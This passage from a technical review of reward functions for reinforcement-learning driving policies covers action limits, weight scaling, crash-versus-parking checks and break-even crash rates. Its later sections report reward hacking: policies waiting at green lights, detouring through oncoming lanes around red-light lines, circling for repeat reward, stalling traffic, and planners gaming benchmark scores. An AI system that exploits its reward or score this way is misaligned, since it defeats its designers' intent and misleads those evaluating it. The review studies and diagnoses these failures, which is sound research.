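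An alternative is to let the policy choose the jerk. The simulator adds up the jerk over time to get the acceleration, so the acceleration can't change instantly. Saxena and colleagues did this in 2019 with a jerk between −4 and 2 m/s³ and a steering rate of up to 0.4 radians per second in either direction. At −4 m/s³, a car needs two seconds to reach a deceleration of 8 m/s². That delay may be acceptable in their slow, dense traffic, but it would be dangerous on a faster road.

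Rowe and colleagues let their policy choose from four longitudinal jerk values (−15, −4, 0 and 4 m/s³) and three lateral ones (−4, 0 and 4 m/s³). At −15 m/s³, the car reaches full braking within about half a second. All the other values are within the comfort term's 5 m/s³ limit, so only emergency braking exceeds it.

A policy that chooses jerk is harder to train, because a single action barely changes the car's path and its effect depends on the car's current acceleration. Rothenhäusler and colleagues therefore let the policy choose acceleration and steering rate, and restrict both at every step to values that keep acceleration and jerk within the comfort limits.

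The simplest way to do this is to clip any excessive command to the nearest permitted value. At higher speeds, clipping sets most of the 13 steering commands to the same boundary value, so the policy loses the fine control that these speeds require. With 2.8 m between the axles and a lateral acceleration limit of 3 m/s², the largest permitted wheel angle is about 19° at 5 m/s but only 1.2° at 20 m/s.

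The method recalculates the permitted range at every step and spreads all the actions across it, with the middle action repeating the previous command where possible. The policy also receives the previous command and the current limits as inputs, because the effect of an action depends on them. In tests on recorded Waymo scenes and an artificial slalom course, comfort violations stayed below 1%, and the cars reached their goals more reliably than with clipping or jerk control.

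Some measures can make driving smoother but don't guarantee comfort. Having the policy choose the steering rate instead of the steering angle filters out sudden changes in angle, but lateral acceleration can still become large. *CaRL* restricts the shape of the probability distribution from which the policy draws its actions, so that full throttle and full braking don't become the most likely choices by default. This left the driving score at 41, but the score doesn't measure comfort, so the test can't show whether the ride improved.

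A fixed acceleration limit also applies in an emergency. For nuPlan, *CaRL* restricts the policy to accelerations between −3.2 and 2.4 m/s², a range derived from human trajectories. Braking from 10 m/s takes 15.6 m at 3.2 m/s², compared with 6.3 m at 8 m/s², so a policy under this limit cannot stop for a pedestrian who steps out 10 m ahead. A policy with a comfort penalty instead of a limit can brake harder and incur the penalty.

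## What the weights imply once the terms are added

A comfort penalty lets the car brake hard at a price, and that price means something only in comparison with the other rewards and penalties. At each step, a weighted sum gives the policy

reward = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where each f is the value of one reward term at that step and each w is its weight. Adding up the steps of a whole drive, without discounting, gives

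return = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + wₙFₙ

where each F is the total of one term over the drive, such as the number of collisions. The weights therefore work as exchange rates between these totals. In the example reward, one collision offsets about 22 seconds of steady driving, since 20/0.09 = 222 steps. Multiplying every weight by ten would change neither that rate nor the ranking of policies.

Abouelazm and colleagues found that most publications add their terms without weights, and they object that this treats safety and progress as equally important. But a plain sum still weights its terms through their scales. LeTS-Drive, a system by Cai and colleagues for driving through crowds, adds three terms without explicit weights. Two of them subtract 0.1 at a time, while the collision term subtracts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5).

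### What a weight depends on

The example reward subtracts 0.02 per metre of lateral offset. If a programmer switched the simulator to centimetres and left the weight unchanged, an average offset of 25 cm would reduce the reward by 0.5 per step instead of 0.005, and steady driving would score worse than parking.

A reward that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published with CARLA may have a problem of this kind. It adds 1 per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage. Knox and colleagues list the damage on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, wrecking the car cancels only the reward for driving 0.02 mm. If the simulator measured damage in much larger units, the same weight could be a serious penalty.

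Step length matters because some terms apply at every step and others only once. Halving the step from 0.1 s to 0.05 s doubles the number of steps in a trip, so the 1 km trip earns 180 instead of 90, while a collision still loses 20. This halves the collision penalty relative to the per-step terms.

Multiplying the per-step terms by the step length prevents this, and Gigaflow does so for its lane terms. Distelzweig and colleagues do the same for their lane-centre term, but their penalties for speeding, low time to collision and harsh driving subtract a fixed amount per step. With shorter steps, those penalties would grow relative to the lane term.

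The discount factor has to change along with the step length. At 0.99 per step of 0.05 s, steady driving still has a value of 9, but the policy's horizon in seconds is halved. A factor of about 0.995 restores the old horizon and raises the value to 18. The horizon also depends on the interval between actions. In a CARLA study by Chen and colleagues, the simulator calculates rewards every 0.1 s, but the policy acts every 0.4 s and the factor of 0.99 applies per action, so the horizon is about 40 s instead of 10 s.

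Trip length matters mainly when there is no discounting. Under the example reward, a 10 km trip earns 900, so a collision penalty of 20 is about 2% of the total, compared with 22% on the 1 km trip. With a discount factor of 0.99, both trips have a discounted return of 9 at the start.

The same collision penalty can have very different effects. Isele et al., Chen et al. and Min et al. all subtract 10 for a collision. Knox et al. estimate that a successful drive earns 0.8 in Isele's junction crossing, 1,225 in Chen's roundabout task and about 1,350 per kilometre in Min's highway task. The penalty is therefore more than twelve times the reward for a successful drive in Isele's task, but less than 1% of the reward for a successful drive in Chen's or for one kilometre in Min's.

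### Eight checks on a reward function

Knox and colleagues chose ten of the 19 publications in their survey for close study and wrote to the researchers for missing details. Only one of the ten had fully described its reward function, discount factor, step length and terminating events. To find common faults, they propose eight checks, which look for:

1. shaping rewards that could change which policy is best
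2. pairs of drives that the reward ranks the wrong way round
3. too high a tolerance for risk
4. loopholes that a policy can learn to exploit, the subject of the next section
5. missing outcomes
6. outcomes that more than one term counts
7. tuning by trial and error
8. an incomplete description of the training problem.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" treats a failure on any of its first five sanity checks as a fault and a failure on any of the last three as a warning. The example reward fails the fifth check because it has no term for red lights. By the paper's count, which it acknowledges is subjective, all ten published rewards it reviewed left out something that matters.

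Abouelazm and colleagues found no other framework for validating driving rewards. They object that driving is too complicated for anyone to check by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour. That objection is fair for loopholes, but the second and third checks need only a few lines of arithmetic.

### A halfway crash or a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway through its trip with a car that stays parked. They presume that anyone with a stake in the matter would prefer staying parked to a certain crash. They add up the rewards without discounting and assume a 1 km trip where a paper does not give enough information.

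Nine of the ten rewards allow this calculation; in the tenth study, by Huegle and colleagues, a collision appears to be impossible. Seven of the nine give the crash a higher return than the parked car. The table shows six of them alongside the example reward.

| Reward | Parked | Crash halfway | Successful trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues (LeTS-Drive) | −120 | −2,342 | −31 |
| Isele and colleagues | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
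| Toromanoff and colleagues | 25 | 599 | 1,200 |
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Chen and colleagues | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 |
| Liang and colleagues | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
| Example reward | 0 | 25 | 90 |

Only LeTS-Drive and the reward of Isele and colleagues pass. (Knox and colleagues print −516 for the LeTS-Drive crash, which omits the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The table gives the full figure, which is the one their later result matches.)

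Liang and colleagues subtract 100 from the reward for hitting a vehicle, but driving half a kilometre at 60 km/h earns 18,000 from the speed term alone.

The example reward fails because the first half of the trip earns 45 and the crash subtracts only 20. A penalty above 45 would pass on this trip, but a 10 km trip would need one above 450. Discounting increases the required penalty further. The crash comes 500 steps after the start, so with a discount factor of 0.99 its penalty counts for less than 1% of its size and would have to exceed about 1,360 to pass. That figure overstates the danger, because the policy chooses again at every step and the penalty is discounted less as the crash gets closer.

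### Kilometres per crash

A real drive carries a risk of crashing, not a certainty. The third check therefore calculates the risk at which driving and parking have the same expected return. Let p be the probability of a successful trip, and let S, K and P be the returns for a successful trip, a halfway crash and a parked car. The two choices are equal when

p × S + (1 − p) × K = P

which rearranges to

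p/(1 − p) = (P − K)/(S − P)

The left-hand side is the number of successful trips per crash. Each successful trip covers the full trip length L, and the trip with the crash covers half of it, so

kilometres per crash = L × [(P − K)/(S − P) + 0.5]

For LeTS-Drive, this gives about 25 successful trips per crash. Its trips are 40 m long, so the break-even distance is 1.02 km. For the junction crossing of Isele and colleagues, it is 0.11 km. The time limit also affects this distance, because a parked car in that task loses 0.01 per step until time runs out. In another version of the task, with a limit of 60 seconds instead of 20, the break-even distance would fall to about 0.05 km if a successful crossing took as long as in the 20-second version.

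Knox and colleagues compare these distances with estimates for American drivers. Their lowest benchmark is a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. They multiply the crash rate of that age group, the highest of any, by 37, which gives roughly 2,000 km per crash. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than this. Under the strictest, LeTS-Drive's, a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager still scores as well by driving as by staying parked. Knox and colleagues exempt the reward of Jaritz and colleagues from this comparison because it was written for a racing game.

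In the example reward, S is 90, P is 0 and K is 45 minus the collision penalty. The formula then reduces to

kilometres per crash = collision penalty / 90

Comparing reward and penalty per kilometre gives the same answer more quickly. The policy receives a reward of 90 per kilometre, so driving has a higher return than parking as long as the expected collision penalty per kilometre is below 90. If the collision risk is the same at every step, discounting doesn't change this comparison, because it shrinks each step's reward and expected penalty by the same factor.

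The table shows the penalty needed for several break-even distances. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites the two human crash rates in the table for comparison.

| Collision penalty | Break-even distance per crash |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 km |
| 100 | 1.1 km |
| 1,000 | 11 km |
| 180,000 | 2,000 km (drunk teenager) |
| 2.2 million | 24,800 km (human drivers in San Francisco) |
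| 72 million | 800,000 km (police-reported crashes in the United States) |
| 90 million | 1 million km |

Converting rewards to money makes a penalty of 90 million look less extreme beside a speed reward of 0.1. Knox and colleagues suggest money as a common unit for reward terms, and note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Suppose an hour of a passenger's time is worth $20. Steady driving earns 0.9 per second, so a penalty of 20 makes a crash equivalent to 22 seconds of travel, or about 12 cents. A penalty of 90 million makes it equivalent to about $560,000, which is not extravagant for a crash that might kill someone.

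The break-even distance does not predict how often a trained policy will crash, because the size of the penalty matters only when avoiding a crash means losing time or comfort. If the car can avoid a crash without either loss, avoiding it gives a higher return at any penalty above zero.

### Taking a gap in traffic

Suppose a car is waiting to join a main road. It can pull into a gap now, at some risk, or wait three seconds for a gap that is certain to be safe. To keep the arithmetic short, we ignore the time the car takes to speed up.

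Under the example reward, pulling out now is worth 9 if nothing goes wrong. Waiting earns nothing for 30 steps, so it is worth 9 × 0.99³⁰ = 6.66. Going now therefore gains 2.34. A crash loses the penalty of 20 and, as calculated earlier, the 9 that the car would have earned by driving on. If q is the probability of a crash, going now has the higher expected return when

q × (20 + 9) < 2.34

or when q is below about 8%. A car that took such a risk at every junction would crash about once in 12 turns. With a penalty of 1,000, the limit is 0.23%, or one crash in about 430 turns. Lowering it to one in a million takes a penalty of about 2.3 million.

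Settings that seem to have nothing to do with safety also move the limit:

| | Penalty of 20 | Penalty of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Example reward | 8.1% | 0.23% |
| Steps of 0.05 s, same horizon in seconds | 12% | 0.46% |
| Discount factor of 0.999 | 2.4% | 0.24% |

The higher discount factor lowers the first limit because the car has ten times as much future reward to lose, but this makes little difference when the penalty is 1,000.

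### Cars that never move

One practical reason not to set the collision penalty at 90 million is that the policy may learn to stand still. An untrained policy crashes constantly, and under the example reward a car that crashes every 50 m earns 4.5 and then loses 20, so it would score higher parked. Driving scores higher than parking only once the policy can exceed the break-even distance between crashes, which is 222 m at a penalty of 20, 11 km at 1,000 and a million kilometres at 90 million. A policy that stops driving before it reaches that distance no longer collects the experience it needs to improve.

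Cornelisse and colleagues describe how this happens in self-play with PPO. A car that acts at random is much more likely to hit a road edge than to reach its goal, so most advantages are negative and the critic's value estimates become too low. PPO then reduces the probability of actions that led to penalties, including strong acceleration, and the cars freeze. They address this by encouraging enough randomness in the policy's actions that some cars reach their goals by accident early in training.

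Another option is to remove a crashed car without penalising it. Most early advantages are then zero instead of negative, and the first lucky arrivals make the actions that led to them more likely. One drawback is that the cars rarely practise situations they can reach only after a long stretch without a crash.

Policies can also get stuck at a standstill when the collision penalty is modest. *CaRL* reports that Roach's driving score, with Roach's own reward, fell from 34 to 2 when the batch size was raised from 256 to 1,024 samples. On many routes the car did not drive, which kept it well positioned and well aligned but gave up the speed reward. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but could not yet steer.

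### Rare crashes and noisy returns

Large penalties also make the return very noisy. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, consider drives whose return lies between −1 and 1 unless there is an accident, which has probability p and a return of −r. Accidents lower the expected return by p × r. If that product is negligible, a reckless policy that completes more overtakes can score higher than a careful one. Holding accidents to one in a billion drives therefore requires r to be far more than a billion. The variance of the return is then roughly p × r², which is larger than r.

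The example reward has the same problem at a penalty of 90 million. If the policy crashes once in a million 1 km trips, the standard deviation of the return is about 90,000, a thousand times the reward for a successful trip. Estimating the average return with a standard error of 9, a tenth of that reward, would take about 100 million trips. Even at PufferDrive's 300,000 steps per second, each estimate would take nearly four days of simulation.

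Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that subtracting a baseline from the return, as PPO does with its critic, is not enough because the baseline becomes just as hard to estimate. They conclude that safety should come from hard constraints outside the learned part of the system, an approach covered later with other alternatives to a weighted sum.

A huge penalty can also leave the other terms with almost no influence. *CaRL* and Cornelisse and colleagues both use PPO with normalised advantages, which involves dividing the advantages by their standard deviation. Suppose a batch of 16,384 steps contains one crash and, elsewhere, the jolt from the first section, which had an advantage of −0.035. With a collision penalty of 20, the crash alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the jolt's advantage becomes −0.15. With a penalty of a million, the standard deviation is about 7,800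 and the jolt's advantage shrinks to about −0.000004, so the policy learns practically nothing about comfort from that batch.

*Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) offers a partial remedy. Its reward uses LeTS-Drive's collision penalty, which reaches 36,500 at the car's top speed of 6 m/s, while driving too slowly loses at most 4 per step. The estimated value of a situation therefore changes drastically near a collision, which makes it hard for a network to learn. The paper's solution is to learn one estimate for collisions and another for efficiency and smoothness, then combine them. This keeps the large penalty and makes the values easier to learn, but crashes remain just as rare in the training data.

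### The reply to the case for small penalties

Knox and colleagues agree that a heavy collision penalty can leave a policy stuck at a standstill, but they reject the conclusion that the reward should be lenient. The size of penalty that causes this depends on how well the policy currently drives, but the reward is supposed to define the task, which should not depend on the learner's skill.

They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or using a small collision weight as temporary shaping and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. Under the example reward, the penalty would have to stay below 90 times the number of kilometres the policy currently drives per crash. That limit is 90 for a policy that crashes every kilometre and 9,000 for one that crashes every 100 km.

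This is a good solution for cars that never move, though Knox and colleagues leave demonstrating it to future work. It does less to reduce noise, because by the time the penalty reaches 90 million, crashes are so rare that the variance is as large as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues feared.

### Whether later rewards pass

Several later rewards score a parked car above one that crashes, at least when only the main terms count. Cornelisse and colleagues give 1 for reaching the goal and subtract 0.75 for a collision, so a drive that ends in a crash scores below zero, while a parked car scores zero. A policy that reaches the goal three times for every four crashes still averages zero, the same as parking. Their training also lets a car continue after a collision, so a car that hits something and then reaches its goal receives 0.25, more than a parked car.

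*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* gives 25 for arrival and subtracts 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Counting only these two terms, rewards and penalties cancel at three arrivals for every five such collisions. Distelzweig and colleagues' most cautious drivers gain 1 for reaching a goal and lose 4 for a crash at 10 m/s, so theirs cancel at four arrivals per crash. At that rate, their goals would have to be 6,200 km apart to match the San Francisco crash rate.

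Other rewards fail the preference test. In *CaRL*, a car that crashes halfway along a route keeps 49 of its 50 points. The developers chose this small penalty so that an untrained policy would not lose points just for starting to drive. In the Tartu reward of Sisask and colleagues, even a driver with the highest collision weight loses only 2 points in a crash at 10 m/s, which is as much as it earns for eight waypoints.

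*Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) limits the collision penalty to 20 or half the reward earned so far, whichever is smaller. Early in training, a car that crashes before earning any reward loses nothing, so the penalty gives it no incentive to stay still. But a car that crashes halfway keeps at least half of its reward, so crashing always scores higher than staying parked.

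*Beyond Policy Support* scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. If the car crashes or leaves the road by more than half a metre, that stretch scores −5 in place of all its progress reward, and later rewards are not counted. Crashing is therefore worse than standing still within that stretch, but earlier stretches keep their rewards. If the progress term reaches 1 per step, a single clean stretch earns up to 27.5, so a long drive that ends in a crash can still score much higher than a parked car.

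Even a very large collision penalty does not guarantee that crashing scores worse than standing still. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) subtracts 500 for a collision and adds 200 for reaching the goal. At every step, it also subtracts the difference between the car's speed and a target of 5. A stationary car therefore loses 500 in 100 steps, as much as it would in a collision, so which outcome scores worse depends on how soon the simulator ends the stationary car's episode.

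*CaRL* judges a reward by its best possible drive. Under its own reward, that is a completed route with no infractions, which also earns the highest driving score. Knox and colleagues compare imperfect drives instead. The difference hardly matters if the policy can always find a perfect drive, but in the gap example every quick option carries some risk, so the reward has to rank imperfect choices.

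Lenient weights have nevertheless produced policies that seldom crash in simulation. In Gigaflow, even the most cautious drivers lose only 4 points of reward in a crash at 10 m/s. Under the reward used by Cornelisse and colleagues, driving would score higher than parking even if half of all drives ended in a crash, yet in 10,000 unseen scenarios 99.8% of their cars reached their goals and only 0.44% collided. This is probably because a car can usually reach its goal without crashing. Consistent with this explanation, their cars collided and left the road more often when the goal was far away and they had only nine seconds to reach it, because they then tried to squeeze past other vehicles and through narrow lanes.

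## Reward hacking in driving policies

The checks in the previous section compare drives that a designer can anticipate, such as one with a crash halfway along the route. Reward hacking often takes a form that no one anticipated, and researchers notice it only when they watch a trained policy drive. Even then it can be hard to recognise, because bad driving also has other causes.

### Three causes of bad driving

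A policy may drive badly because its reward favours bad driving, because it has not finished learning, or because its training simulator differs from the test simulator or road. More training can help a policy that has not finished learning, but it only makes a policy that exploits its reward better at doing so.

Knox and colleagues propose a test for loopholes, the fourth of their eight checks. The designer takes a recorded drive that contains the bad behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and calculates the return of both versions. If the bad drive has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. If the corrected drive has the higher return, the policy has failed to learn behaviour that already earns more reward. Equal returns suggest that the reward lacks a term.

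In the parked-car example from the section on lane keeping, a lane weight of 0.2 makes waiting behind the car worth 0 and passing it worth −2.0, so if the policy waits, the reward is at fault. With a weight of 0.02, passing is worth 8.35, and a policy that still waits needs more or better training.

In the self-play experiments of Cornelisse and colleagues, cars froze early in training. By this test, that was a learning failure, since reaching the goal would have earned more reward than standing still. Well-trained policies can get stuck too. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most remaining failures of one such self-play policy are timeouts, in which the car keeps giving way or stays in a deadlock.

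Wei and colleagues reload the simulator at an earlier moment and let the same policy try again in other driving styles, from cautious to aggressive. The policy then learns from retries that complete the task without causing new or earlier accidents for other vehicles. This resolved a substantial share of the timeouts with 1 billion extra training steps, 1% of the original training. That suggests the timeouts were a learning failure, but the study ranks retries by outcome rather than by return, so it did not test whether the policy was exploiting a loophole in the reward. Scoring each retry with the original reward weights would test this. Reloading also lets other road users react to the corrected driving, which they cannot do when a recording is edited by hand.

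A flaw in the simulator can let bad driving earn a high reward even when the reward function is sensible. In early experiments by Sisask and colleagues, cars took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, because the simulator did not limit tyre grip. A faster car reaches its waypoints sooner, so the loophole test would have suggested that the reward was at fault. The team instead corrected the physics by giving each vehicle a limited, randomly drawn coefficient of friction.

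*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of unexpected behaviour in machine learning. It likewise separates flawed rewards from flawed environments, but describes the boundary as fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task. In one case, a policy trained inside a world model of the video game *Doom* found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting. This trick would usually fail in the real game. Rahmani and colleagues warn that driving policies can exploit errors in world models in the same way.

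### Waiting at green lights

*CaRL* retrained Roach on the newer CARLA leaderboard and found that the policy sometimes learned to wait at green lights. Under Roach's reward, a car standing at a red light earns the full speed reward with no risk of a collision. CARLA's lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so a car that waits through the green soon earns that reward again.

Suppose a light is red for 30 seconds and green for five, and a stationary car earns a reward of 1 per step on red and 0 on green. Over the full cycle, the car averages 30/35, or about 0.86, per step. A policy that drives imperfectly and earns 0.8 per step would earn more by standing still.

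Discounting makes waiting less attractive at the start of a green light, because the zero rewards come first. The table gives the value of each choice when the light turns green, using Roach's discount factor of 0.99 and its collision penalty of 7 at 6 m/s.

| Choice | Value |
|---|---|
| Wait through every green light | 59 |
| Drive on and never crash | 80 |
| Drive on and crash once a minute on average | 68 |
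| Drive on and crash every ten seconds on average | 37 |

With these numbers, waiting is the better choice for any policy that crashes more than about once in 32 seconds of driving. This fits the team's observations. Their example of a car standing at a green light comes from a model trained on roughly 2 million samples, a fifth of the full run, and in many runs the policy later stopped waiting at green lights.

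Some reward hacking survived, however. One fully trained model approached a green light at 4 m/s, slowed to 3 m/s near the light, and accelerated to 5 m/s once past it. The team presumes that it slowed to catch the next red, and the arithmetic supports this. At 4 m/s, Roach's speed term gives at most 0.67 per step, so spending 30 seconds at a red light instead of driving at that speed gains about 32 in discounted reward. Slowing by 1 m/s for two seconds loses about 3, so it increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of catching the red by more than about ten percentage points.

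The team found the problem by looking at renderings of the drives. They fixed it with *CaRL*'s route-completion reward, which gives nothing for waiting. Shortening the red lights instead would have hidden the problem. With five seconds of red and 30 of green, a stationary car would earn an average reward of only 0.14, and the flaw in the reward would go unnoticed until someone used the policy in a town with longer red lights.

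### Driving round a red light

Sisask and colleagues trained their policies on a map with 436 km of lanes. Each episode takes place in a 200 m by 200 m square. The policy controls 32 vehicles, a tenth of which start parked. The square also contains up to 48 stationary vehicles and some pedestrians on fixed paths. All traffic lights are off in half of the episodes. In the rest, each light starts in a random state and stays in each state for a random time between 0.5 and 10 seconds.

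The simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction. A car that crosses the line on red loses between 0 and 1 in reward, depending on its weight for this term. For the CARLA tests, the team set every weight to its maximum and drove each route three times. On the leaderboard's test routes, whichever of their two models drove better ran red lights at more than a hundred times Gigaflow's rate.

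To find out why, the team inspected 110 of the violations by hand and judged that 16% were reward hacking. In those cases, the car avoided the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and driving round the end of the line, which covers only the entering lane. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be between about 10% and 24%.

The reward terms show why driving through the oncoming lane to avoid a red light could increase a car's total reward. Waiting ten seconds at the light delays about two waypoints worth 0.25 each. If the simulator compares the car's heading with the direction of the oncoming lane, driving against traffic for two seconds loses up to 0.5 through the alignment term, half the maximum penalty for crossing the line. But for half of the drivers in training, the alignment weight is so low that the same detour loses at most 0.05. The cars in the CARLA tests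 had the maximum alignment weight, so they may have carried over a habit that mainly benefits drivers with lower weights.

The remaining 84% of the violations came from a difference between the training rule and CARLA's rule. In training, a car commits a violation if its outline touches the line while the light is red. CARLA also counts a car that has already crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red. The policy obeyed its training rule, and a designer could remove these violations by using CARLA's rule in training.

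To close the loophole, Sisask and colleagues propose an additional penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red. The penalty would have to allow for a car that entered legally on yellow and may still be inside when the light changes. A policy will not necessarily exploit such a loophole, however. They note that Gigaflow's policy hardly ever ran a red light, even though, as far as they can tell, Gigaflow modelled its lights in much the same way.

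### The missing reward at stop signs

The same policy often drove past stop signs without stopping. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop lines from give-way lines, and give-way signs are much more common in the city, so the team treated every line as a give-way line and did not penalize crossing one. The table shows the findings from recordings of 117 violations.

| What happened at the stop sign | Share |
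|---|---|
| There was no other vehicle, or none that the car had to interact with | 62% |
| The car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign | 24% |
| The car did not stop and created a dangerous situation | 14% |

Most of these cases reflect a missing reward term rather than reward hacking. At an empty junction, the car gets no reward for stopping, and stopping delays its next waypoint. If the junction has a give-way line, the team also wanted the car to drive through. The dangerous 14% are harder to explain, since the collision penalty should already discourage them.

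A follow-up test checked whether the stop lines affected the policy's behaviour. The team built 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line would collide if both kept their speed. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes, contrary to the rule. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed its behaviour in only one scene. The cars had learned to negotiate with each other and, as far as the test could show, to ignore the lines.

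The reward also has no specific term for pedestrian crossings, where the policy stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of 64 scenes. A penalty for passing someone waiting to cross would be simple to add. Stop lines are harder because the team has not yet found a general way to calculate whether a car gave way. They suggest learning that behaviour from human driving data.

Other failures came from differences between Tartu and CARLA. When the policy pulled out to pass a vehicle and met oncoming traffic, both cars braked and neither moved again. In self-play, the oncoming car runs the same policy and may make room, but CARLA's traffic does not. The policy also stopped partway through tight turns that it had room to complete, probably because it had not trained on similar ones. Changing the reward would not obviously fix either problem.

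### Driving in circles

In the best-known case of reward hacking, Clark and Amodei trained a policy in 2016 to steer a boat in the racing game *CoastRunners*, using the game's score as the reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course. As Dharna and colleagues retell it, the boat circled widely in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet scored 20% more than human players on average.

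Knox and colleagues describe the general pattern as an agent that moves in a loop to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. The example reward has this loophole because it rewards speed in any direction and gives no bonus for reaching the destination, where the episode ends. With 100 m to go, finishing the trip is worth 9 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) = 5.7. Turning into a roundabout and circling forever at 10 m/s is worth 9, if the car drives as smoothly and stays as well centred as usual.

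An arrival bonus above 9 would make finishing the better choice. With a discount factor of 0.999, endless driving is worth 90, so the bonus would have to exceed 90. Without discounting or a time limit, no bonus would be large enough.

Rewarding each stretch of the route only once is safer. *CaRL* does this with route completion, and the Tartu reward does it with waypoints. Under the Tartu reward, a car that drives in circles can still collect the small reward for moving along its lane, but this adds up to 0.0125 in five seconds, compared with 0.25 for a waypoint over the same time. A later section covers a form of shaping whose rewards cancel out over any closed loop.

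Knox and colleagues found no blatant reward loopholes in the driving papers they surveyed. They suspect that researchers had noticed any such loopholes and adjusted the reward before publishing. Published cases therefore probably understate how often reward hacking occurs during development. The remaining cases were subtler. For example, the rally cars trained by Jaritz and colleagues kept to the centre of the track on bends that a racing driver would cut.

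### Traffic that stands still

In two further cases, rewards for speed led cars to stop. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a simulated motorway with an on-ramp, where the designer wants short journeys for everyone but rewards the average speed of all cars. The car that the policy controls stops on the ramp and never moves again. Motorway traffic no longer has to make room for merging cars, so it flows faster and raises the average. Everyone behind the stopped car waits indefinitely.

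*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) uses traffic examples to distinguish three kinds of faulty reward. A reward may contain the right goals with the wrong weights. It may measure a goal by the wrong quantity, as when average speed stands in for journey time. Or it may measure the right quantity over too small an area. Changing the weights fixes only the first fault. In the ramp example, the designer has to change what the reward measures.

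*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports a similar failure in a model that generates simulated drivers. An early version achieved a speed score six times that of the main model by suppressing movement. Of the drivers it controlled, 76% stalled, and average speed was 61% of that in the recorded traffic, against 95% for the main model. The developers caught the problem with separate measures, including the share of cars that moved less than 0.1 m per step.

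### Policies tuned on benchmark scores

Developers now often train a planner to imitate human driving, then improve it through reinforcement learning with a benchmark score as the reward. Such a score may seem safer than a home-made formula because many researchers have examined it. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared released planners before and after the reinforcement-learning stage.

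Most of their tests use NAVSIM, a benchmark in which the planner proposes a path for the next four seconds of a recorded scene. A simulated controller follows the path, and the benchmark scores the resulting motion much as nuPlan does. The table gives four of the comparisons. Direction compliance measures whether the car drives in the correct direction, and heading jitter is the total wobble in the planned path.

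| Planner | Score | Direction compliance | Lane keeping | Heading jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive 2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

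Every score rose, but the first three planners got worse at keeping their lane and planned less steady paths. NoRD improved on all four measures. It started from a much lower score, which left more room for real improvement, and it can choose only from a fixed set of paths derived from human driving.

Zhu and colleagues also, in effect, tested the score for loopholes by editing planned paths and scoring them again. They built 42 pairs of paths that matched in almost everything the score measures, except that one path in each pair ran against the direction of travel for 8.8 m on average. The mean scores differed by 0.00002, because direction has a weight of zero. Smoothing DiffusionDrive's paths removed 70% to 74% of the jitter and changed the average score by less than 0.01. Since wrong-way driving and jitter have almost no effect on the score, a policy can develop either one when it accompanies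 something that the score does reward.

The benchmark gives comfort a weight, but only 0.14% of the tested drives failed the comfort threshold, so it hardly distinguished one planner from another. The controller also smooths the planned path before the benchmark measures it. After reinforcement learning, ReCogDrive's planned peak acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's peak acceleration along its direction of travel rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

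The controller can determine whether reinforcement learning raises or lowers a planner's score. In a test on 288 difficult scenes, the planners received new camera views and replanned every half second. With the controller, reinforcement learning raised Qwen-Drive's score from 0.697 to 0.834. When the simulator instead placed the car exactly at the planned positions, the same training lowered the score from 0.787 to 0.398 and increased the number of road departures from 26 to 111. Both sizes of ReCogDrive also improved with the controller and got worse without it, while NoRD improved in both cases.

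In recordings of an earlier set of Qwen-Drive runs without the controller, 83% of plans had the car slowing down between half a second and one second ahead. But each new plan raised the planned speed for the same moment by 2.2 m/s on average, which kept postponing the braking. A benchmark that scores one plan at a time cannot detect this delay.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) found a related fault in another planner. After imitation training, the planner's paths, given fixed camera images, started 0.64 m/s faster than the car's current speed. Reinforcement learning on a score for single paths raised the benchmark score but left the offset at 0.70 m/s. Training in which the planner's earlier plans determined the car's speed and position brought the offset to −0.07 m/s.

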